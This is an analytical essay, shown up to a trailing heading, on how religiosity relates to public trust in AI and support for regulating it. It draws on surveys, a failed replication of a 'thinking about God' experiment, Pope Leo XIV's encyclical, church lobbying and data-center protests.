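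All of this may apply mainly to Christians. The international survey included 2,675 Hindus in India and 1,144 Muslims in Malaysia, but the team's analysis combined all 20 places into one figure, so it doesn't show whether devout Hindus or Muslims are wary of AI in the way devout Christians are. Both Pew surveys were also done before ChatGPT came out, when few people had talked to an AI that could hold a conversation.

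Some later research finds no such wariness. Fel and Kozak (2025) report that Christians had moderate feelings about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most intense and varied ones. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* finds that, among students in Poland and the United Kingdom, those who practiced their religion more often were more willing to express trust in AI. Students are young and use AI a lot, so the link between religion and trust in AI may be different among older people.

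Religious people also worry about what AI will do to their faith. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly, found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. Lifeway defines evangelical beliefs by strong agreement with four statements about the Bible, salvation and converting others. A national poll with questions only about jobs or safety would miss this concern.

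### Use of AI and trust in its advice

Religious Americans use AI despite their worries about it. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* (2026) reports that practicing Christians use AI more often than most Americans, both at work and at home. Two years earlier, the American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults and found practicing Christians more skeptical of AI than the general public, according to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (2024). Their attitudes may have changed, but people can also use a technology often and remain skeptical of it, as many do with social media.

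The strongest evidence that religious people are open to AI's advice comes from Zheng and colleagues, who surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025. They asked how often people prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). People who practiced their religion more often also tended to seek a chatbot's advice more often, with a correlation of 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. These correlations are more than three times the size of the negative ones in Jackson's surveys.

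After the team controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice was associated with a score 0.30 points higher for advice-seeking. By that estimate, someone who prays and attends services every day would score 1.8 points higher on advice-seeking than someone who never does either.

The link between religious practice and asking AI seems to come mostly from a general habit of asking for advice. In both studies, Zheng's team averaged how often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious, and religious people had higher averages. That habit statistically accounted for 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second. A woman who asks her sister, her doctor and an online forum about a moral problem is likely to ask ChatGPT too. Part of this pattern could be an artifact of the questions, because people who tend to choose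 high numbers on a frequency scale would appear to pray often, ask friends often and ask AI often.

The team's second explanation is that religious people are more inclined to see AI as a moral authority, perhaps because they are used to consulting clergy and scripture. The evidence for this is weaker, because in the second study religious practice no longer clearly predicted that view once the team controlled for age, education, politics and the other background factors.

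In the Barna survey, which Gloo helped to produce, practicing Christians expressed both trust in AI and fear of it. Among them, 61% would trust AI's advice on financial stability, 54% on having a sense of meaning or purpose, and 48% on growing spiritually. They trusted AI more than non-practicing Christians did on nearly every topic. Yet 83% of practicing Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture (compared with 74% of all adults), and 73% worried that it would cause people to lose their faith.

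Pastors are much more wary of AI than their members. Only 12% of pastors would trust AI's advice on spiritual growth, a quarter of the share among practicing Christians. Even so, Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that most pastors do not want AI to avoid difficult theological questions. More churchgoing could make people more wary of AI if congregations adopt their pastors' views. But practicing Christians hear more sermons than non-practicing ones and trust AI more, so either pastors seldom preach about AI or their members aren't persuaded.

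Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Barna asked people how far they would trust AI's advice to them, while Pew asked what role AI should have for everyone. Church Times reports that in Pew's 2025 survey of 5,023 Americans, 73% wanted AI kept entirely out of giving advice on belief in God. The same research found Americans more open to AI for forecasting the weather and developing medicines. Someone might find a chatbot useful for reading Romans and still not want it to counsel a teenager who is doubting their faith.

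Some religious people may object more to AI leaving out religion than to its influence. *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (Axios, 2026) reports that a consortium of universities released three studies that year showing that AI models often left faith out of their answers on subjects such as grief, guilt and marriage. Americans expected answers to moral questions to mention religion. Devout users with this complaint want chatbots to change, which is a different political demand from wanting fewer chatbots.

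### Does thinking about God make people trust algorithms?

A correlation between religiosity and trust in AI cannot show that religion causes the trust. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) tested for a causal effect in eight experiments with a total of 2,462 people. They prompted only some participants to think about God, then asked them all about recommendations from AI or from humans on matters such as food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Those prompted to think about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendations.

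The researchers proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and notice how fallible humans are, so a human expert's advice seems less superior to a machine's. They also tested whether the effect arises because God and AI both seem mysterious, and found no support for this. They reported matching results in data on robo-advisers (programs that choose investments) from 53,563 people in 21 countries.

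The result did not replicate. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) reran the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures, and found an effect that was not statistically different from zero. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations between 0.00 and 0.03 for the first four experiments.

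*Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024) proposes that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions for thinking about God and on what they already think of AI. Moore's team did not repeat the other three experiments or address the data on robo-advisers. But an effect that disappears when careful researchers repeat the procedure is unlikely to shape the views of millions of voters. Zheng's correlations don't depend on these experiments, but their cause has not been demonstrated.

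### Support for regulation

Nobody seems to have measured well whether religious people want stricter rules for AI than other people do, but polls show that most voters already want caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 American voters, including majorities in every group, favored developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

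With support this high, a more religious public could not raise it much. Suppose 40% of a country's voters are religious, and 85% of them want strict rules for AI, compared with 75% of everyone else. Overall support is then 79%. If the religious share rises to 45%, support becomes 79.5%. A much larger revival would still add only a percentage point or two. Religious voters could have more effect by caring more about AI than others do, or by wanting different rules.

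People who fear AI don't necessarily support regulating it. A conservative evangelical may fear AI but distrust the federal government even more, so she might prefer that churches and parents set the limits. A Catholic who has heard the pope call for international oversight might want governments to set them. Both would look equally worried in a survey of attitudes to AI.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. American religiosity hardly grew, if at all, over those five years, so AI itself, or news about it, seems to affect opinion far more than religion does.

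### Age, education and politics

Religious people differ from others in ways that also affect what they think of AI, most clearly in age. In a hypothetical group of 100 young and 100 old people, 30 of the young and 60 of the old are religious. Whether religious or not, 60% of the young and 30% of the old use AI. Overall, 40% of the religious people use AI, compared with 49% of the others. A pollster would report a gap of 9 points even though religion makes no difference within either age group.

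Education could skew the comparison the other way in the United States. Americans with graduate degrees attend services more often than those who only finished high school, and better-educated people tend to use AI more. This may partly explain why practicing Christians use it so often. In Europe, where people with graduate degrees attend less often, the link between education and AI use would make churchgoers look reluctant to use AI.

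In the Lifeway figures, concern about AI's influence on Christianity also varied with education. It was 67% among churchgoers with some college education and 56% among those with a bachelor's degree, almost as big a gap as between people with and without evangelical beliefs. Lifeway compared one characteristic at a time, so education could explain some of the apparent effect of evangelical belief.

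Politics is harder to control for. Republicans attend services more than Democrats, and the parties may disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to religion. Jackson's team still found its American result after controlling for party, education, age and sex. But if a church makes its members more conservative, and they then adopt conservative views of AI, controlling for politics would hide a real effect of religion.

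The adjusted figures are mostly the right ones for the argument about AI upheaval. A bookkeeper who turns to religion after losing her job does not become older or less educated, so her view of AI could shift only by the part of the difference that religion itself causes. The adjusted effects on dislike of AI are small, and the larger adjusted effect that Zheng found is on asking for advice.

### New believers and lifelong ones

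Nearly all of these surveys compare people with settled religious habits. Someone who joins a church because of an AI crisis may think differently about AI.

First, the crisis itself shapes opinion. Suppose that two years after a wave of layoffs, 70% of a congregation's new members want strict limits on AI, compared with 50% of its lifelong members. If most of the new members are laid-off clerks, and 70% of laid-off clerks who never joined a church also want strict limits, then joining made no difference, and the new members would have voted the same way without a revival.

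New members may also have joined for reasons other than belief. People who joined churches after the Mississippi flood of 1927 apparently did so for material help and did not become more devout. Members like these may have no opinion on whether AI engineers are playing God. They might adopt the congregation's views after several years of sermons, but a politician would expect a sudden revival to change opinions faster than that. Some newcomers, such as the people who found San Francisco's Epic church through ChatGPT, may even feel warmly toward AI.

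There is a little evidence on people who attend church less often. In Lifeway's survey of churchgoers, 31% of those who went one to three times a month said they were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 26% of those who went more often. If newcomers resemble occasional attenders, they will be slightly less worried than regular attenders. The study of Polish and British students also compared students whose religiosity had changed with those whose religiosity was stable, but its summary of the result contradicts itself.

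It also matters which congregations grow. Strict churches gained the most after the 1927 flood, and evangelical ones grew faster in American recessions. If the same happened after AI layoffs, the churches that grew would be those whose members worry most about AI and Christianity. If people instead became more devout within their own tradition, the effect would be simpler, because they could draw on what it already teaches about technology.

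To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask the same people about AI and religion before and after a crisis, and compare those who joined a congregation with similar people who did not.

### AI as an idol

Religious traditions also give people ways of understanding AI that polls about risk and benefit don't capture. Jews, Christians and Muslims use the word "idol" for something people have made and then treat as a god. On this view, AI is dangerous when people trust it for what only God can give, even if it works perfectly. Zheng's team notes that the Vatican has cautioned against putting human artifacts in God's place. In the US, 65% of practicing Christians and 79% of pastors told Barna they were concerned about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God.

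The concern that AI could become an idol leads mainly to demands on users. A pastor who shares it is likely to tell his congregation to pray before they consult a chatbot, which no law can require. The concern can also put pressure on the people who build or run these tools. The organization behind Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024 and removed its clerical title within two days, after a public backlash.

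The idol argument could affect regulation of products that claim religious authority or encourage dependence. Parents who think a companion chatbot is taking God's place in their child's life would have reason to support age limits. But secular parents support such limits to protect children's mental health, so here too religion might do more to strengthen existing support than to add votes.

### AI as a sign of the end times

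In a 2022 Pew survey of more than 10,000 American adults, 39% said humanity was living in the end times, including 63% of evangelical Protestants and 76% of people in historically Black Protestant churches. But only 10% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime. For many people, then, "the end times" seems to mean an age of moral decline or disaster more than an event they expect to see.

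People who expect the world to end soon may see less reason to support policies that protect the distant future. The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce tested this in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change* (2013). Using American survey data, they found that believers in the Second Coming were less likely than others to support government action against global warming. The difference shrank but did not disappear when they allowed for party and ideology. In Pew's 2022 data, 51% of those who thought they were living in the end times called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who did not.

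The comparison with AI is imperfect because the two issues have different timescales. Much of the benefit of cutting emissions comes decades later, so it matters much less to people who expect Jesus to return soon. But many people expect AI to take jobs or cause disasters within a few years, and someone who thinks Jesus will return in 30 years still has reason to care about losing her job within three years.

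End-times belief could also lower support for AI policy by making people fatalistic. If AI is part of a disaster that scripture foretells, no agency can prevent it, and the sensible response is to repent. Confidence in God's providence could have a similar effect. Johnson claims that people panic about AI because they have lost this confidence, so those who still have it may feel less need for a regulator.

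Other readings of prophecy would make people more active. The Book of Revelation describes a ruler who prevents anyone without his mark from buying or selling. Christians who connect this with AI might campaign against facial recognition, digital identity cards and automated control of payments. But they might also oppose a treaty to create an international body to oversee AI, because that body could look like the world government they fear.

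Members of Hutchinson's congregation in South Carolina ask about AI and the end times, which shows that people with end-times beliefs can also be very concerned about AI, but not which policies they would support. The climate research is a reason to expect somewhat less support from such believers for measures whose benefits are far off, such as research on risks from AI systems that do not yet exist. End-times belief could either raise or lower support for measures against dangers that people can already see.

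### AI as an object of devotion

A few people respond to AI with worship. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion, examined an early and mild form of this in *Blessed by the Algorithm* (2020). She collected tweets in which people used that phrase when a platform promoted their posts or an app offered them good work. They were attributing their luck to an unseen power that rewarded them for reasons they did not know. Many were surely joking, but Singler argues that such jokes show how easily people apply religious ideas to AI, and that technological progress does not automatically make people think in secular ways.

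Singler also studies new religious movements built around AI. The best known is Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to prepare for a godlike AI. It did not attract a large following, and he closed it after a few years, though he later announced a revival. Chatbots have since made a private version of this kind of religion possible, because a person can have long conversations with something that seems to know everything and is always available.

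Nobody knows how many people treat a chatbot as divine. Zheng's team cites news reports that millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities. Most of those users probably want help with prayer or scripture from something they know to be a program. *God(bots) and Authority* (2025), unfinished when its authors presented it, examines about a dozen such tools, including how they present themselves. Research on the tools cannot show what users believe. Finding that out would require interviews or surveys designed to ask about it.

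People who revere AI could make political demands opposite to those of most churches. Someone who thinks a particular model is a god, or speaks for one, would have strong reasons to oppose a law that let the government alter it or switch it off. AI upheaval might create more such believers if people who lost their jobs found comfort in a chatbot and came to revere it. For now, Christians who worry about AI replacing God almost certainly outnumber people who want it to.

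## What churches and other religious bodies are doing about AI

Religious bodies can influence AI policy without a religious revival, because they already have members, lobbyists and access to politicians. Many have published statements about AI, and the Catholic Church is also lobbying American lawmakers. So far there is no clear case of a religious body changing a law on AI. Religious leaders disagree about what they want, and some of them are building AI products.

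### What the pope has asked for

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, the most prominent religious statement on AI. It is an encyclical, a letter of papal teaching to the whole Catholic Church. Leo writes that abstract talk about ethics is not enough, and asks for strong laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept their responsibility. He also wants regulators to restrain "the distorting effects of technological power", as National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* reports.

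Pope Leo XIV is not against AI itself. In an August speech published by the Vatican (2026), he told Catholic legislators that their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it. The year before, he urged Catholics to help build ethical AI, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025).

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a summary of his position given to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Leo XIV (2026) argues that people can change or reject uses of AI. He also argues that a reliable system is better than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control. He wants the poor to share in the benefits, and he wants companies and governments to answer for their decisions about AI, so that people can challenge those decisions and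 get a remedy for any harm. For example, a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications might have to let rejected applicants see why they were rejected and appeal.

Leo opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, for two reasons. In the encyclical, he writes that AI systems have no experiences, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. In the October speech, he added that personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

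The worry about responsibility would apply even if machines could feel. If the law treated an AI system as a person and the system ordered the wrong dose of a drug, its maker might tell the patient to sue the system, which may own nothing. But corporations are already legal persons, and a law could give an AI system some rights while keeping its maker liable. The argument about experience would rule out more kinds of personhood, but it depends on a view of machine minds that some philosophers dispute.

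Leo said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective and informed human control. He warned that people on target lists or in border-control databases risk becoming mere data points. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Governments have discussed such weapons there since 2014, so it would be hard to credit a ban to the pope.

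Leo's call to "disarm" AI can be read in two ways. In the October speech, he connected it with weapons and human control. Anthony Granado, who represents the American bishops in Washington, told the Register it meant slowing AI down. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a company from training a much more capable chatbot, so lawmakers who wanted to follow the pope could reach very different conclusions.

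Pope Leo said that perhaps the most urgent challenge is to create institutions, especially international ones, that can put ethical principles into practice. This is the main point of Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). Leo did not specify in his five points whether such an institution would inspect AI companies or only publish standards for them to follow.

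The Vatican has also set up a commission on AI, with members from four of its departments and three papal academies, according to USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*. The commission may help the Church produce more specific proposals. The pope can make binding rules only for Vatican City, which has had a decree on AI since January 2025.

### Catholic lobbying in the United States

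On 2 June 2026, eight days after the encyclical's release, the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States, part of a Catholic religious order, sent congressional leaders a letter about the document's implications for AI policy. Chris Kellerman, the priest who wrote the letter, told the Jesuit magazine America that he wanted lawmakers to be able to find the encyclical's policy measures without reading the whole text.

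The letter covers subjects including economic inequality, defense, children and workers' rights. Kellerman asks that AI support the human person, protect the environment and children, and help reduce inequality. Few politicians would openly oppose any of that. Kellerman himself says the Church must avoid principles too vague to use, as well as technical prescriptions beyond its expertise. He cites the pope's call for age limits on platforms as an example of a usable recommendation.

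One of the main disputes in Washington is whether a national AI law should override state laws. Most American AI regulation has come from the states, and the Trump administration has tried to stop it. Kellerman says the pope takes no side in this dispute. A lawmaker could therefore cite the encyclical in support of a national law that replaced strict state rules with weaker ones.

The Jesuits planned to follow the letter with meetings in Congress and to ask people in their network to meet their representatives and respond to alerts about bills. This lobbying could matter in a district with a large Jesuit university, but technology companies are spending more than ever on lobbying about AI.

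American bishops have supported specific bills, including these three:

| Bill | What it would do | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act (US Congress) | Require safety features for minors and more parental control, including over some chatbots | Stalled in the Senate since 2025 |
| Stop Harms From Addictive Social Media Act (Minnesota) | Require parental consent for social media accounts of children under 16 | Became law |
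| Ban on recreational chatbots for minors (Minnesota) | Keep children from using AI chatbots for recreation | Failed |

The one bill that passed concerns social media more than AI. The encyclical can't explain either result in Minnesota, because the state constitution required the regular session to end by 18 May, a week before the encyclical came out. Earlier Catholic lobbying could have helped the bill pass, but many parents and secular groups also want such laws, and the bishops also supported the bill that failed.

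The federal bill already has 76 co-sponsors in the Senate, more than the 60 votes usually needed to overcome opposition there, so the bishops' support may add little unless it persuades the Senate's leaders to hold a vote.

Catholic lobbyists report more interest since the encyclical. Granado says everyone he talks to is excited about Leo. Jason Adkins, who directs the Minnesota Catholic Conference, says legislative staff asked for a study group on the text. Both men are paid to influence lawmakers, so they have reason to see interest as influence. Still, a request for a study group is at least a specific sign of attention. Granado says only that he hopes the attention will lead to action.

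*The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and credits the Church with grounding the American debate in questions about what it means to be human, which politicians had failed to do. That claim is about how people talk, and there seems to be no study of whether speeches or bills on AI have changed since May. Most voters wanted stricter rules before the encyclical, so a lawmaker who quotes the pope may be using him to defend a position that was already popular.

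President Trump's order of 2 June, which asks AI companies to voluntarily share certain models with the government, also came soon after the encyclical. Granado sees it as a possible change of attitude in the White House, but the order deals mainly with national security, and Granado describes nothing that connects it to the pope.

The Church may find allies on the American right. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that the Catholic Church could provide moral leadership on AI but the US government could not. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) cites this remark and argues that the Church and the populist right have much in common on AI. But Vance made the remark before tension developed between the Vatican and the administration.

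A better sign of influence would be a bill containing language that first appeared in the Jesuit letter, or a lawmaker who changed a vote after hearing from Catholic constituents. Nobody has reported either so far.

### Evangelical statements and calls for a halt

Evangelical Protestants have no pope, so their denominations' statements carry less authority, even among their own members. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI at its 2023 meeting. Delegates called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. They affirmed that only God can create life but said new technologies offer great opportunities.

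A former head of the Southern Baptist ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that the denomination's resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist but are a serious indicator of what members agree on. Baptist Messenger (2026) reports that delegates to the 2026 meeting passed a resolution on the importance of in-person church as technology grows. That resolution is about how Baptists should worship, so it contains few requests for Congress or AI companies.

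Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, has worked with other religions instead. In October 2025, he signed a statement on AI ethics with leaders and scholars at the Vatican, and its principles include accuracy. He describes the statement in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026), an opinion article for The Wall Street Journal. He expects AI to bring great improvements but thinks people of faith must help shape it, a position that an AI company could accept without changing what it builds.

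Two other evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump in May 2025 supporting rapid development of AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems. They opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control, and they asked Trump to have advisers consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Their position would allow most current products but could restrict what the leading companies are trying to build next.

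Some religious leaders want to stop that work for now. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the statement.

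Leo did not ask for a ban on superintelligence in any of the five points of his October speech, but the Vatican is listening to people who want one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attended a small private meeting earlier that day. Marcus (2026) writes in *Report from the Vatican* that Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made recommendations there, and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the meeting that AI's current path is untenable.

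These calls have not stopped AI companies from building more capable models. The religious signatories may have made the idea of a halt more respectable to believers, but no one seems to have tested that with a poll.

### Sermons

Churchgoers hear a sermon every week, while a papal document may never reach most of them. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor whose congregation is anxious about AI, told his members one Sunday that "AI wants to be God". Higgins sees sermons like this as a new political risk for AI companies, some of which already face anger about data centers. He quotes an argument that churches are good at giving frightened people a way to speak up for themselves and their communities.

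A sermon about the end times gives people a reason to worry about AI but no legislation to support. Hutchinson was also responding to questions his congregation had already asked. If most sermons on AI begin this way, pastors may be reflecting their members' fears more than creating them.

Most American churchgoers hear their clergy talk about politics or social issues (The Christian Post, *Most churchgoers say clergy talk about politics, social issues from the pulpit*, 2026). But in a Lifeway Research survey, 93% of Protestant pastors did not plan to endorse candidates from the pulpit, even if their churches would face no legal consequences (The Christian Post, *93% of Protestant pastors don’t plan to endorse candidates from the pulpit*, 2026). Churches are therefore more likely to affect AI politics by making members care about the issue than by backing a candidate who promises to regulate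 it.

No one seems to have counted how many sermons mention AI or tallied what they recommend. Reporters are more likely to notice a pastor who connects AI with the Book of Revelation than one who recommends it for planning church events.

### Churches that use and build AI

Many religious organizations are adopting AI while their leaders warn about it. American congregations use AI to translate services live into several languages without a team of interpreters. Nassar (2026), a Palestinian Christian, suggests in the opinion article *Can AI help ancient Christian communities worship together?* that this could also bring ancient Christian communities together. Live translation is a practical benefit for a church with members from several countries, and it may make the congregation less receptive to a sermon against AI.

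Most pastors think churches should have policies on AI, but many churches have none (Mbah, *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*). If churches have not decided how their own staff should use chatbots, many are probably not ready to campaign for a particular national AI law.

Some Christians have built companies around AI. Longbeard, led by Matthew Sanders, makes Magisterium AI, a chatbot that uses Catholic teaching to answer questions. The company bought volumes from the Vatican to scan for the chatbot, and is also scanning the works of spiritual teachers such as Saint Augustine. Sanders told Deseret News (2026) that he was trying to collect everything the Church has ever said. Gloo, the church technology company, is also interested in AI that Christians trust.

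Such companies could push AI politics in a different direction from Hutchinson's sermon. They need capable models, so they would probably oppose a law that made those models scarce or expensive. They also have reason to want chatbots to represent religion accurately. At the Vatican, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints presented his proposal for testing the moral judgment of AI programs. If AI companies adopted such tests, religious bodies could change how chatbots behave without new laws.

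Since 2016, the Vatican has also held the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door meetings in Rome with prominent technologists. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* summarizes the writer Elias Wachtel's view that technology leaders can use these meetings to show that they take ethics seriously, while the Church, which has had its own scandals, can improve its image.

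Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to the Associated Press's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV thanked him and accepted an invitation to "walk together". The magazine *America* also treats Anthropic as something of an ally, because the company wrote in June that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing".

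People inside AI companies can change what those companies build sooner than Congress can pass a law, so allies there could be valuable to the Church. But a company that agrees with the pope in public still faces pressure from competitors and investors. A good test would be whether it made a sacrifice, such as delaying a product, that it would not otherwise have made. Neither Olah's speech nor the June post shows a company doing so.

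Others in the industry expect the Church to have little influence. Creative Good (2026), a newsletter, relays a New York Times report from a San Francisco mansion where AI entrepreneurs meet. The entrepreneurs agreed that the encyclical would have little effect on Silicon Valley, and wondered whether Silicon Valley might influence the pope. According to an article in The Times of London, excerpted by the Oxford humanities center TORCH, Vatican warnings had so far failed to affect what American technology leaders do.

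Religious investors can also apply pressure as shareholders. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors who question companies about their conduct, welcomed the encyclical's position on the concentration of corporate power, according to OMI JPIC USA (2026), the justice office of a Catholic religious order. Shareholders can force a vote at a listed company such as Alphabet, which owns Google, but such votes are usually advisory, and Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the voting power.

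### Other religions and governments

Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Sunni Islam have no single leader who can speak for all their members, so their positions on AI policy are harder to identify. Some of their leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020 to promote principles such as transparency, inclusion and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders followed in Hiroshima in 2024.

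The Rome Call shows that leaders of very different religions can agree on general principles, but not that their followers share those principles. It creates no legal duties, and Microsoft and IBM have continued to sell AI since signing it.

Some Jewish authorities have been much stricter. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York forbade their followers to use AI at all. A rule like this can affect daily life more than a papal document does, because members of a close-knit community can see whether their neighbors obey it. But the rabbis were protecting their own community from AI, and such a ban requires no government action.

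Some Buddhists have instead given AI a religious role. By May 2026, a Buddhist order had consecrated an AI monk, which led the Swiss broadcaster SRF to ask whether this was more than a marketing gimmick. Singler (2026), in *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, lists SRF's story among the media coverage of her field.

Governments with an official religion have mostly embraced AI. Saudi Arabia, where Islam is the state religion, launched a national AI company, Humain, in 2025. In Iran, where clerics hold supreme power, the head of a state-linked technology organization told the Financial Times in 2023 that AI could not replace senior clerics but could help them issue a religious ruling in five hours instead of 50 days.

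India has no official religion, but a Hindu nationalist party governs it. The authorities used AI cameras to monitor crowds at the 2025 Maha Kumbh, a Hindu festival that drew hundreds of millions of visits, and offered pilgrims a chatbot. Despite the monitoring, at least 30 people died in a crush.

These cases suggest that a very religious country need not restrict AI. But they are weak evidence about how religious voters would affect policy in a democracy, since Saudi Arabia's rulers don't face elections and Iran's clerics decide who can run for office. India, a democracy, is a more useful case. Its government appeals to religious voters and has treated AI as a way to serve pilgrims.

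### Data centers

Within AI politics, one might expect local churches to matter most in the protests against data centers, because residents can attend a hearing in their own town and councils can refuse a project. Johnson describes protesters in Louisville, Kentucky, who unrolled red ribbon and chanted "Shame!" at planning meetings, and a crowd in heavily Republican Mercer County that jeered a commissioner as he tried to explain his vote. He also writes that local leaders often apologize for having considered such projects, so the protests seem to have some effect.

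Johnson thinks the hearings resemble revival meetings because they give mostly unchurched people the community and sense of mission that church once provided. If so, more religion might reduce protest, since people who returned to church would no longer need the hearings for that.

However, he has no data on who attends the protests. He cites a Gallup finding that only three in ten Americans go to church regularly, so about 70 percent of a typical crowd would not be regular churchgoers even if religion had nothing to do with the protest. His theory would need that share to be clearly higher among protesters than among their neighbors. Residents also complain about electric bills and water pollution, which could worry them whether or not they go to church.

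Johnson thinks data centers bring jobs and tax revenue, so he isn't a neutral observer. But his article shows that Christian beliefs can lead to support for AI. He argues that machines can't become conscious because only God creates souls, and concludes that Christians can dismiss the wilder fears about AI. Leo also denies that machines have experiences, but he asks for stricter rules.

Congregations might instead organize the protests. A church has a meeting room, a mailing list and people who trust one another, all of which help fill a public hearing. Higgins quotes the view that churches give people a way to speak up, which would lead us to expect such organizing. But neither Higgins nor Johnson reports a congregation organizing a data-center protest, and there seems to be no survey of the protesters' religion.

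Such a survey would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask people at hearings how often they attend services, whether they used to go more often, and who told them about the hearing, then ask neighbors who stayed home the first two questions. If Johnson is right, a larger share of the protesters than of their neighbors should have stopped going to church. If congregations are organizing the protests, many of the protesters should have heard about the hearing at church.

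## How a more religious public could change AI policy

Religious bodies have issued many statements on AI but can point to few results so far. A revival would bring them more followers, but that alone would do little to make religious people's views reach policy (premise 5).

The change in national support for a policy equals the rise in the share of believers, multiplied by the gap between believers' support and everyone else's. With the 10-point gap assumed earlier, a 5-point rise in believers adds only half a point to national support.

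Clergy could achieve more by persuading people who already believe. In a country where 40% of adults are believers, if one in ten of them came to support strict AI rules, national support would rise by 4 points without any revival. This assumes believers listen to their clergy about AI, but practicing Christians in the United States trust AI's advice far more than their pastors do.

### Organized minorities and well-placed allies

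Most American voters already want caution on AI, so public disagreement is probably not holding up legislation. The Kids Online Safety Act has stalled even though most senators co-sponsor it.

Politicians worry more about people who will change their vote over an issue than about people who only have an opinion on it. Suppose a member of Congress won her last election by 4,000 votes, and 80% of her constituents favor strict AI rules but choose candidates for their views on taxes and immigration. She can ignore their views on AI. But if 3,000 local church members who voted for her would switch to her opponent over one AI bill, she has to pay attention, because each switch cuts her lead by two votes and 3,000 would defeat her. If upheaval made existing believers more devout, this kind of pressure could grow, since devout members are probably easier to organize.

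Small groups can have even more influence where parties govern in coalitions. Israel's ultra-Orthodox parties have always held less than a fifth of the seats in parliament, but several governments have needed them for a majority, and the parties have used this to win money for religious schools. A religious party in that position could demand an AI law that most voters have never thought about.

A few well-placed people can sometimes change policy without the public first becoming more religious. Between 1996 and 2009, many American states adopted faith-based initiatives, measures that favor religious organizations, for instance by helping them provide publicly funded social services. The American Economic Association's *A quiet revolution*, based on an interview with Jeanet Bentzen, attributes these measures to a small network of evangelical lawyers, scholars and politicians, not to rising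 religiosity in those states. Bentzen's team compared states that adopted the measures early with states that adopted them later. After the measures took effect, people attended church more often and became more conservative on abortion and LGBTQ+ rights, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Faith-based initiatives increase religiosity and conservatism in the United States* (2026).

In this case policy changed religion. The same could happen after AI layoffs if governments paid congregations to feed or retrain displaced workers. Church attendance would rise, and observers might wrongly attribute the increase to fear of AI rather than to government funding.

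### Income support after job losses

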